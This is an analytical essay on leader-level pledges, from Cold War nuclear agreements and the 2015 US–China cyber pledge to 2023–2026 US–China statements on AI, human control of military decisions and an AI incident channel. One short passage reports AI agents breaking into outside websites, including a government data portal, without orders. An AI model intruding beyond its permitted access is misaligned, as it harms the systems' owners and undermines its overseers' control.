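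There was also little support in the United States for a better version of the pledges. RAND (1982) found no consensus among the American political elite on policy towards Moscow, because its members disagreed about the nature of the Soviet system and whether it could change. People who thought the Soviet Union would cheat on any rules had no reason to help write clearer ones.

### Could clearer rules have worked?

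In 1983 the American Committee on East–West Accord, a private group that favoured better relations, urged the two governments to negotiate precise ground rules for named regions, including a ban on the direct or indirect use of combat forces. This would have removed the worst fault of the Basic Principles, their vagueness, because Cuban soldiers in Angola are easier to identify than an "effort to obtain unilateral advantage".

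Agreements about a particular place had precedents. The 1971 four-power agreement on Berlin covered access to one city in some detail, and the 1974 communiqué credits it with a key role in European stability. After the 1962 missile crisis, the two powers reached an understanding that Moscow would keep offensive missiles out of Cuba and Washington would not invade it. When American officials saw signs of a Soviet submarine base there in 1970, they could refer to that understanding, and the Soviets backed off.

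But Berlin and Cuba were unusual because each superpower knew what the other would fight for, and the local parties had little chance to upset the arrangement. Neither was true of the wars of the 1970s. In Angola, a ban on combat forces would have covered both the South Africans and the Cubans, but not covert money or arms shipments. In the Ogaden, the same ban would have prevented Ethiopia from getting the troops it used to expel an invader. A rule that protected frontiers would have favoured Moscow in the Ogaden and Washington in Afghanistan, so neither government could know in advance which rule it would want in the next war.

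Clear regional rules would also have caused political trouble. To write them, Moscow and Washington would have had to discuss how much each could do in other countries, and those countries would have called it a condominium, or joint rule by the superpowers, as the Europeans did in 1973. Sadat resented even the vague 1972 communiqué, and he could have ignored a detailed code as he did the communiqué.

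George (1986), in *US-Soviet Global Rivalry*, considered the 1972 experiment and later proposals for codes of conduct and concluded that such general approaches were unworkable. He preferred that the two governments compare their stakes region by region and agree on norms to match. On this approach, the useful agreement in 1973 would have been a specific one about Egypt and Israel, close to the understanding Kissinger had suggested in his June memorandum.

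George was cautious about how much this could achieve, noting that the superpowers often had trouble working out their own interests in a region, let alone telling each other about them in time. Washington, for example, decided how much it cared about Angola only after the war there had started, and the Senate then decided otherwise. George therefore put some of his hope in regular talks between officials about regional problems, which the two governments had begun to develop in the 1980s. Such talks would not prevent every surprise, but they would have given Soviet officials a reason to raise Angola and American officials a deadline for answering.

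## Later pledges between leaders, 1985–2022

Ronald Reagan took office calling détente a one-way street, but in his fifth year as president he agreed to a broad pledge of his own. He met Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, in Geneva from 19 to 21 November 1985, and they issued a joint statement (Reagan Library, 1985). It mentioned neither the Basic Principles nor the 1973 Agreement, but it reused some of the phrasing of the 1970s. The two sides were "conscious of the special responsibility" they had for peace, and they promised not to seek military superiority, a term about as hard to define as unilateral advantage. People remember the statement for the two sides' agreement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

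### Reagan, Gorbachev and the sentence of 1985

The sentence came from Reagan, who had used it in a radio address in April 1982 and again in his State of the Union address of January 1984, when speaking directly to the Soviet people. In another address, reproduced by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, he said he had used it "many times" and hoped to rid the world of nuclear weapons "in part by finding a reliable defense against them". He meant the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his missile defence research programme, which Gorbachev went to Geneva hoping to stop. Gorbachev could accept the sentence without accepting SDI, and officials finished the joint text during the last night of the summit.

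Reagan and Gorbachev then described the result differently, as Nixon and Brezhnev had done in 1972. According to the National Security Archive (2005), Gorbachev stressed the sentence at home and played down the quarrel over space weapons, while Reagan presented the summit as a victory in which he had kept SDI and pressed Moscow on human rights. The difference did less harm this time because the sentence states a belief and commits neither government to any particular action, so Moscow could go on fighting in Afghanistan without contradicting it.

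The rest of the statement was more practical. The two leaders agreed to speed up the arms talks, endorsed the principle of 50 per cent cuts in nuclear arms, and said negotiators would work out how to verify any agreement. They ordered a study of centres for reducing nuclear risk. They also promised to continue regular expert exchanges on regional conflicts, the kind of talks George recommended.

In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up the risk reduction centres, which exchange notifications of missile launches and other prescribed messages. On 8 December that year Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by May 1991, according to *Arms control and disarmament agreements*, a list compiled by the Stockholm International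 Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Each country could inspect the other's missile sites at short notice and kept a permanent watch on one of the other's assembly plants. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, capped each side at 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules.

The sentence probably did not cause these treaties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, talks on intermediate-range missiles began in 1980, collapsed when the Soviets walked out in November 1983, and resumed in January 1985, ten months before Geneva. Brezhnev said publicly in 1981 that it was madness to count on winning a nuclear war, and Reagan said much the same in 1982, so both governments already professed the belief when the talks broke down.

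Soviet policy changed. At Reykjavik in October 1986 Gorbachev agreed to reduce Soviet missiles in Asia as well as Europe, and in June 1987 Moscow proposed a worldwide ban close to the one Reagan had originally requested. Gorbachev also accepted intrusive inspections. The best case for the sentence's importance is that it helped him defend these concessions at home. The Supreme Soviet, the national legislature, formally welcomed it after the summit, and being able to quote the American president on the futility of nuclear war gave Gorbachev a better argument against generals who wanted more missiles. But on this account, the sentence only helped him argue for a policy he already wanted. He and Reagan repeated it in their December 1987 summit statement (Los Angeles Times, *Bilateral Post-Summit Statement*, 1987), by which time they also had a treaty.

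The INF Treaty did not last either. In 2014 Washington accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. It later identified the missile as the 9M729 and raised the matter in the treaty's commission for such disputes. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own, and the treaty lapsed in August 2019. A clear text and a standing commission could not make Russia comply, but they let Washington accuse it of breaking a specific range limit with a specific missile. Carter had nothing so exact to cite when he complained about Afghanistan.

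### The sentence repeated, 2021–2022

Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin met in Geneva in June 2021 and reaffirmed the 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. They also began a strategic stability dialogue for officials to discuss what should follow New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

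On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France issued the sentence together. They had prepared their statement for a Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference, which was due to open the next day until the pandemic delayed it. At such conferences, countries without nuclear weapons usually complain that the five have done too little to disarm, and a joint statement gave the five something to show them. Russia had by then massed about 100,000 troops near Ukraine. Its foreign ministry said it hoped the statement would help reduce international tension, according to The Moscow Times (2022).

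Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, 52 days later. Putin warned that anyone who stood in Russia's way would face consequences "such as you have never seen", and within days he ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto higher alert. On 27 April he threatened a "lightning-fast" response to outside interference.

On a strict reading, Putin had not broken the January statement. The five leaders had agreed that nobody should fight a nuclear war, but they had also written that nuclear weapons should "deter aggression, and prevent war", and Putin could say he was deterring NATO. None of them had promised not to make nuclear threats. The statement allowed a government to use the fear of nuclear war as cover for a conventional one, which is what the three Western signatories accused Russia of doing.

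In August 2022, when the delayed NPT conference met, a Russian official opened his country's address by reading a message from Putin that contained the sentence. The Pioneer's *Russia repeats Putin's new message against nuclear war* interprets the message as an attempt to retreat from the threats. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine* reports that the delegates could not agree on whether to condemn those threats.

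The 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" was more useful to other governments. After Biden met President Xi Jinping in Bali in November 2022, the White House reported that both had repeated it and opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Most G20 members condemned the war that week. Xi could more easily repeat a statement China had already signed than criticise Russia in new words, and China's objection may have carried some weight in Moscow. But fear of a Western military response, Russia's own battlefield prospects and the doubtful value of nuclear weapons in Ukraine also help to explain why Putin did not use them. Outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

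### Who remembered the 1973 Agreement?

In *The Nuclear Risk Dimension of the War On Ukraine* (June 2022), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, said that Putin's threats violated the 1973 Agreement. He cited Article II, which covers threats against either party's allies.

Kimball left out Article II's words about a premise, which weaken the article, but he still had a good case. Putin directed his warnings at America's allies, among others, and the circumstances clearly endangered international peace. The invasion was a plainer breach than the threats, because Article II also covers force against "other countries".

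Neither the American nor the Russian government seems to have cited the 1973 Agreement in public. In December 2021, Moscow sent Washington a draft treaty on security guarantees, in which the parties would reaffirm the 1985 sentence and their commitments under four older operational agreements. These cover nuclear accidents, incidents at sea, the risk reduction centres and dangerous military activities. The 1973 Agreement is not among them.

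The two governments nevertheless did roughly what the 1973 agreement's consultation clause requires. Their defence ministers spoke twice in October 2022, when Moscow was claiming that Ukraine planned to use a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that spreads radioactive material. In November the CIA's director, William Burns, met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Ankara to warn him about the consequences of using nuclear weapons. As in 1973, officials consulted because they were worried, not because the agreement required it. Unlike Nixon's advisers, Biden did not raise the alert level of American nuclear forces.

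The 1973 Agreement is formally still in force, because it has no end date and Russia took over the Soviet Union's treaty obligations in 1991. The United States registered it with the United Nations on 12 February 1974, less than four months after the alert, according to the official text of the *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War*. A serious breach allows the injured party to suspend or end a treaty but does not end it automatically, and neither government appears to have done either.

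Few specialists count on the 1973 Agreement. SIPRI's list of bilateral treaties omits it, though the list includes several treaties that have lapsed. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending New START, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Al-Monitor's *Russia is ready for a new world with no nuclear limits* (2026) reported that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, had said days earlier that his country was ready for a world without nuclear limits. In May he said that Moscow had suspended its dialogue with Washington on strategic stability, according to Aris (2026), in *Moscow has closed the Ukraine ceasefire dialogue with the US*. The 1973 Agreement has outlived all the treaties that capped the two countries' long-range arsenals, mainly because neither government gives up anything by keeping it.

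### Missiles that point nowhere

In their January 2022 statement, the five nuclear powers also reaffirmed that none of their nuclear weapons were targeted at one another or at any other state. The United States and China had already made this promise to each other in Beijing on 27 June 1998, when Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that they would not target their strategic nuclear weapons at each other's countries. The announcement suited Clinton because *The Washington Times* had reported that spring, citing the CIA, that 13 of China's 18 long-range missiles were aimed at American cities.

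A missile's target is stored as data in its guidance system, and crews can change it within minutes. The change doesn't show in satellite photographs of a silo, and neither country allowed the other to inspect its missile computers. Neither government could therefore catch the other cheating or prove its own compliance. The promise did little to reduce danger, since a government that had decided on nuclear war would retarget first, and its only real benefit was that a missile launched by accident might land in the ocean.

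In *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the research organisation CNA, McDonnell (2023) examined three attempts at US–Soviet nuclear cooperation between 1955 and 1966. He found that cooperation is more likely to last when neither side worries about the other gaining more, when leaders think in the long term, and when cheating is hard to conceal. The 1998 pledge easily meets the first condition, because neither side gains anything from it, but it completely fails the last. It has lasted anyway, and Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao repeated it in 2009. Because cheating would be easy to conceal, the pledge's survival is poor evidence that either side has kept it.

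### The cyber pledge of September 2015

Washington and Beijing made a more testable pledge in 2015. For years American companies and officials had accused Chinese military hackers of stealing designs, price lists and negotiating plans and passing them to Chinese firms. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) for hacking American metal, nuclear and solar companies. China denied the charges and withdrew from a joint working group on cyber issues.

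In April 2015, Obama signed an executive order that allowed the Treasury to freeze the assets of foreigners who carried out or profited from serious cyberattacks. At the end of August, *The Washington Post* reported that his administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies. Xi, who was due in Washington for a state visit within weeks, first sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's security chief, and American and Chinese officials negotiated for several days.

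Obama and Xi announced the result on 25 September. According to the White House fact sheet, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

Each phrase limits the promise:

- "Knowingly support" leaves out hackers whom a government tolerates but can claim not to know about.
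- "Intellectual property" and business information exclude personnel files, such as the records of some 22 million people that hackers had recently stolen from the US Office of Personnel Management.
- "With the intent" permits spying for national security, so the same stolen aircraft design could be legitimate in the hands of an air force and forbidden in those of an airline manufacturer.

Even so, the pledge is far more precise than a promise to avoid "unilateral advantage", because it specifies an act, a kind of target and a purpose. The two countries also agreed that ministers would meet twice a year to review how each responded to the other's requests for help with cybercrime, and that a hotline would handle disputes. Obama said the question was whether actions would follow the words, and he kept the sanctions available.

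The terms were unequal in practice. Washington said that it never stole secrets for American companies, so by its own account it gave up nothing. China had more to lose from compliance, but Xi could not admit this because he had told an audience in Seattle three days earlier that his government did not engage in commercial theft in any form. The pledge let him promise to stop such theft without admitting to any in the past.

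### Did the theft stop?

The main figures come from a June 2016 report by FireEye, an American security company that investigated break-ins for its customers. FireEye reviewed 262 compromises of company and government networks by 72 groups it believed were based in China, and found that compromises had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years.

The decline is harder to credit to the pledge because FireEye found that it began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi spoke. The timing better fits the indictments of May 2014. It also fits Xi's campaign against corruption, which made it riskier for PLA hackers to sell stolen data on the side, and his reorganisation of the armed forces, which moved their units under a new command at the end of 2015. FireEye thought several of these causes had worked together. The threat of sanctions may have helped keep the numbers down in late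 2015 and 2016, but the fall began before the executive order existed, so the threat cannot have started it.

FireEye could also count only the intrusions it detected. CrowdStrike reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to enter the networks of seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the pledge, beginning the next day. Some of the fall may therefore reflect better concealment, or a shift of work from easily detected military units to more careful hackers at China's Ministry of State Security. A US indictment from December 2018 supports this suspicion. It charged two Chinese men, who prosecutors said worked for the ministry's Tianjin bureau, with breaking into companies that manage computer systems for clients, which gave them access to the clients' data. Prosecutors dated the campaign from about 2014, so it was under way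 while FireEye's numbers were falling.

For a time, American officials believed that the pledge had made a difference. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said in November 2018 that Chinese hacking had dropped markedly after 2015 but was now "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. The US Trade Representative reported the same month that China was still conducting and supporting cyber theft. That office had a motive to find violations because it was justifying tariffs on Chinese goods, but the indictments rested on detailed technical evidence, and several allied governments publicly supported the December charges.

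By then the regular meetings had ended. The ministers held three rounds of talks on cybercrime before Obama left office. President Donald Trump's administration replaced these with a broader dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity. The two sides met once under it, in October 2017, and reaffirmed the 2015 commitments. The trade war began the next year. With tariffs already in force, Beijing could no longer expect restraint in cyberspace to spare it economic punishment, and American officials no longer had a regular meeting at which to present their evidence.

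China's foreign ministry denied the accusations in December 2018, saying that Washington had invented facts and that the Chinese government had never taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets. Xi had taken the same position before he made the pledge. The pledge set no standard of proof and named no third party to judge the evidence. The two accused men stayed in China, beyond the reach of American courts.

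## What American and Chinese leaders have said together about AI, 2023–2026

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden first made artificial intelligence a subject for the two governments at Woodside, California, in November 2023, eight years after Xi and Obama announced the cyber pledge. By the end of November 2026, American and Chinese presidents had met five more times, and AI appeared in some form in the public record of every meeting.

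American and Chinese leaders issued no joint text on AI in these years. The record consists of readouts, which are each government's own accounts of what the leaders said or agreed, and remarks by individual officials. Officials from the two governments probably negotiated any unusual wording that both published. If only one government reports an agreement, the other can abandon it without having to retract anything.

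| Occasion | What it covered | Form of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, 15 November 2023 | Government talks on AI | Separate readouts that match on the talks |
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | One day of talks between officials | Separate accounts, each with its own complaint |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Separate readouts in nearly the same words |
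| Busan, 30 October 2025 | AI as a possible field of cooperation | Chinese readout, as a remark by Xi |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | A dialogue between the two governments | Chinese spokesman's account |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Separate statements, close in substance but with different terms |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Humans in military decisions (US); AI under human control (China) | One US official's account; Chinese readout |

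### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Four days before Woodside, the *South China Morning Post* reported that the two leaders would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but they made no such pledge. The White House reported that they had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems and "improve AI safety through U.S.-China government talks". The Chinese foreign ministry listed a government dialogue on AI among the things the presidents had agreed to set up. Only the White House stated a purpose for the talks, so Beijing could use them to raise US controls on exports of advanced chips, which Xi had complained about at Woodside.

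Six months later, on 14 May 2024, White House and State Department officials met a delegation led by Yang Tao, a senior Chinese diplomat, in Geneva. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its side had taken a stern position on American restrictions and had argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. The two sides did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office.

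Biden and Xi were more specific in Lima, where both governments reported, in almost identical words, that the two leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both readouts add that the two countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" way.

The commitment to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons required no new concession from Washington. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to match it. It probably required little change from Beijing, since the Chinese leadership has always kept tight personal control of its nuclear weapons. The commitment also covers only the decision itself. A government could let software detect an apparent attack, rank the targets and recommend a launch, and would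 still keep its word as long as a person gave the order. Neither country can verify that the other is keeping even this limited commitment, because nuclear command arrangements are among their most closely guarded secrets. Still, a launch that no human ordered would clearly break it.

### Busan and Beijing

Trump's first meeting with Xi in his second term, in Busan, South Korea, added almost nothing on AI. According to the Chinese readout, Xi listed AI among the fields with good prospects for cooperation, along with telephone fraud, money laundering and infectious disease. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) leads with Chinese promises on fentanyl ingredients and rare earths. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed chips, which he treated as a product to sell.

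Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that four days after he left, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, asked about AI at a daily briefing, said the two leaders had held constructive exchanges and "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments on this issue". Guo gave no date and did not say which officials would take part. He spoke of promoting the development of AI as well as improving its governance, a wider remit than the White House gave the talks in 2023.

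American reporting agreed with Guo that there would be talks. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the two governments were planning to meet before Xi's visit to Washington. The meeting would be the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. It would come more than two years after the Geneva round, although both governments had called the subject urgent.

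### Two texts from one summit

The September talks took place alongside trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described them on 21 September as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the weekend's meetings to work on a channel for AI incidents.

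The White House published its account of the summit late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese foreign ministry published its own on Saturday. They agree on the main points. The two countries would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange in or by November, and create a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The word "next" suggests that both governments counted the talks before the summit as the first exchange.

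The American and Chinese texts use different names for the dialogue and its incident channel. In the American text, they are the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". In the Chinese text, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, they are the "China-US AI Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Super intelligence, or SI, had become the Trump administration's preferred term for artificial intelligence that month.

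According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence". Reuters reported that month that Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence". That is well short of adopting the term, and the Chinese name for the dialogue is better evidence of what Beijing thought it had agreed to.

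Outside the administration, the two terms mean different things. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people in every field. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used it that way in a November essay, where he doubted that humanity could keep control of one "1000x smarter and more capable than humans". A reader who understood the American text that way could conclude that the channel was for machines that did not yet exist. Nobody in either government appears to have meant this, and the Chinese wording makes it unlikely that Beijing would argue it, but the ambiguity could still cause confusion if it first came up during an emergency.

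### What counts as an incident?

The more serious gap, found in both texts, is that neither government defined an "incident". Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether the word covered "a stolen model? an AI-enabled intrusion? a market crash?" He also asked who would staff each end of the channel.

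His two questions are connected, because each kind of incident would need different officials and a different sort of message. If Chinese hackers stole an American company's model, Washington would be making an accusation that Beijing had strong reasons to deny. If a trading system set off a crash, finance ministries could usefully share information. If an AI agent broke into foreign computers without orders, the government of the country it came from would have to admit that one of its own companies had failed, possibly before knowing what had gone wrong.

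The channel looks most useful in the third case. OpenAI had acknowledged in 2026 that its agents had broken into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November, called a hotline "a step in the right direction" for such events. If agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he wrote, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A hotline would let Washington give that assurance within minutes, but it would give Beijing no way to check it.

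ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Neither government explained how the two lines would relate to each other, though an incident such as an AI agent's intrusion into a naval network would seem to belong on both.

Bessent described the plan most fully in New York on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He described the channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to "serious incidents",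 a term that implies a slightly higher threshold than "incidents" alone but leaves it undefined.

Trump was less eager. In September he had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to approve talks. But Chan considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

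### Shenzhen: Bessent's account and Xinhua's

Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC about an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the trip's major achievements. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, quotes him at length.

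He described the agreement in more than one way. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then in the same sentence that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A little later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version covers every military decision, including which target a single drone strikes, while the later ones cover only the start of a major operation. A commander who approved an offensive and then let software pick the targets would satisfy the later versions but might break the first.

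Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article, notes that armies already use AI to recognise objects in drone footage and assess threats, but that recognising a target is different from deciding to destroy it. The administration has not explained whether a person must confirm each strike or only the operation as a whole.

Both governments have long had their own answers to this question, and neither answer is strict. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve every shot. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, China called some autonomous weapons unacceptable, but it described these as weapons that no human could control during the whole task and that nobody could switch off. Either government could probably agree to Bessent's sentence without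 changing anything it was doing.

In the English version of the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He does not mention military decisions. The remark is Xi's proposal, and Xinhua does not present it as something the two leaders had agreed.

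The fuller Chinese report, Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), gives Xi's remarks first, then Trump's, then what "the two sides" agreed. Xi's remark about human control is in the first part. In the second, Trump says that the two countries should cooperate more on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", so Xinhua used the American term when it reported Trump's words and the ordinary Chinese one for Xi's. The only agreement in the third part is to draw up an action plan for relations in general. A syndicated report on NDTV said that both sides had pledged greater cooperation on AI according to the Chinese readout, but in the readout each leader recommends it separately.

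VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported the following week that the agreement on military decisions "was not included in any written statement released after the talks". VOA had no obvious motive to play the agreement down, since it is a government broadcaster and had adopted the administration's own term for AI.

Bessent may still have been right about the conversation. He was beside Trump when the meeting opened, and Xi's phrase about human control is close enough to Bessent's account that the two leaders could easily have said something about weapons. But Bessent was also promoting the results of a trip that critics thought had produced few. Beijing's behaviour in 2024 counts against a firm agreement. It published the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons in nearly the same words as Washington, so the Chinese foreign ministry is willing to put its name to this kind of commitment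 once officials have settled the wording. It did not do so in Shenzhen, which suggests that officials had not settled the wording or that Beijing preferred a general phrase. Udinmwen (2026) observed on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

The two governments did agree to a joint text with Russia in Shenzhen that day. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives it in full. Its four short points cover reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. In the fourth, Xi, Vladimir Putin and Trump repeated the 1985 sentence and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI, although the Lima commitment would have fitted naturally into the fourth point,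 and including it there would have committed Russia as well.

Kitsch Liao, who works on China at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an opponent does. Unless someone specifies which decisions belong to people, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. Even then, a human would be involved in each decision, as Bessent's formula requires.

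### The chip rules of 16 November

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Earlier controls mainly covered chip sales to China. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power without importing anything. According to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

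Before the meeting, the administration moved to close loopholes in its controls on AI chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. At the meeting, Xi said the two sides should constructively manage disagreements that they could not resolve at once, which NDTV took as a veiled reference to the new rules.

The restrictions broke no promise about AI, because the leaders have promised nothing about chips in their statements since 2023. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

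At a news conference on 20 November, Trump said that the United States and China could work together on safeguards for super intelligence, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in the article, thought Washington wanted to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. Global Times is a Communist Party newspaper, but Bessent would be unlikely to dispute Cui's description.

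Trump's wording on safeguards is also a small piece of evidence about Shenzhen. He spoke of them as something the two countries could establish, on the same day his Treasury secretary reported that one had been agreed.

### "Strategic stability"

In arms control, strategic stability usually means that neither side could gain by striking first with nuclear weapons, so neither has to hurry in a crisis. Biden and Putin used the phrase in roughly this sense for the dialogue they began in 2021. American and Chinese leaders now apply it to their whole relationship, including trade and Taiwan, and nobody has published a definition that both sides accept.

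Reciprocity entered the two countries' joint language in Beijing in May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The Chinese version had added "respect" by November, when Xi said in Shenzhen that the leaders had given the relationship a new meaning "based on respect, fairness and reciprocity". Bessent, in his New York speech, wanted a constructive relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", and the White House had titled its September fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

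The differences between these lists reflect the two governments' different concerns. For Trump's officials, fairness and reciprocity are largely about trade. In his opening remarks in Shenzhen, Trump praised the new US–China Board of Trade for bringing "greater balance to a very lopsided relationship" (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Chinese officials usually use "respect" to ask other governments to leave alone China's political system and its claim to Taiwan. Wu Xinbo, an international relations scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, said that American handling of Taiwan bears directly on strategic stability (Global Times 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*). Similarly, He Weiwen, of a Beijing research institute, counted the new chip rules among the negative factors that Washington had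 introduced and needed to address.

American analysts mostly saw Xi's framework as a way to gain time. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, judged that it seemed intended to prolong the trade truce and forestall new tariffs and export controls. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, found strategic competition unchanged and expected later meetings to test commitments and limit risks. After Shenzhen, Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group said that the United States had strategically "gained nothing" while China had secured more room on Taiwan and technology. That claim is hard to reconcile with chip rules that had just become stricter.

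Some Chinese scholars think the phrase is useful for AI in particular. Fudan University (2026) argued in an analysis published ten days after the Beijing summit that the new framework had helped to bring AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. This argument has some merit, because officials can more easily discuss a dangerous technology with a rival when their leaders have already said that the relationship should be stable. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford University forum, were less sure what the newly announced channels would deliver.

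According to Xinhua, the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for building the relationship and carrying out the leaders' earlier agreements. Xi wanted officials on both sides to keep pace with their presidents, lengthen the list of areas of cooperation and shorten the list of problems. The Chinese foreign ministry did not give the plan's contents or timetable, or say whether it would cover AI.

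The American reading of the plan is harder to establish. Washington had not yet published an account of the talks when the Chinese readout appeared. The White House's *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), a fact sheet on Trump's four days in the Philippines and China, followed on 20 November. Its title suggests that the administration wanted Americans to associate the trip with economic and security gains. Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, called the meeting the friendliest of the year but said, in remarks reported by NDTV, that it would not alter the basic American choice to compete with China.

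### The dialogue after Shenzhen

The Board of Trade shows what these two governments do when they want a body to function. Trump and Xi agreed to create it in May, it began work in late September, and it held its first full meeting by video on 13 November. Ten days later, its agriculture working group held two days of talks in Beijing on farm products and market access (News, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026).

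The AI dialogue dates from the same May summit, but there is much less public record of it. Both governments had set its next exchange for November, and Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. Xinhua's reports of that meeting mention neither a session of the dialogue nor the incident channel. Officials may have met without publicity, or the two governments may have treated the leaders' conversation as the scheduled exchange.

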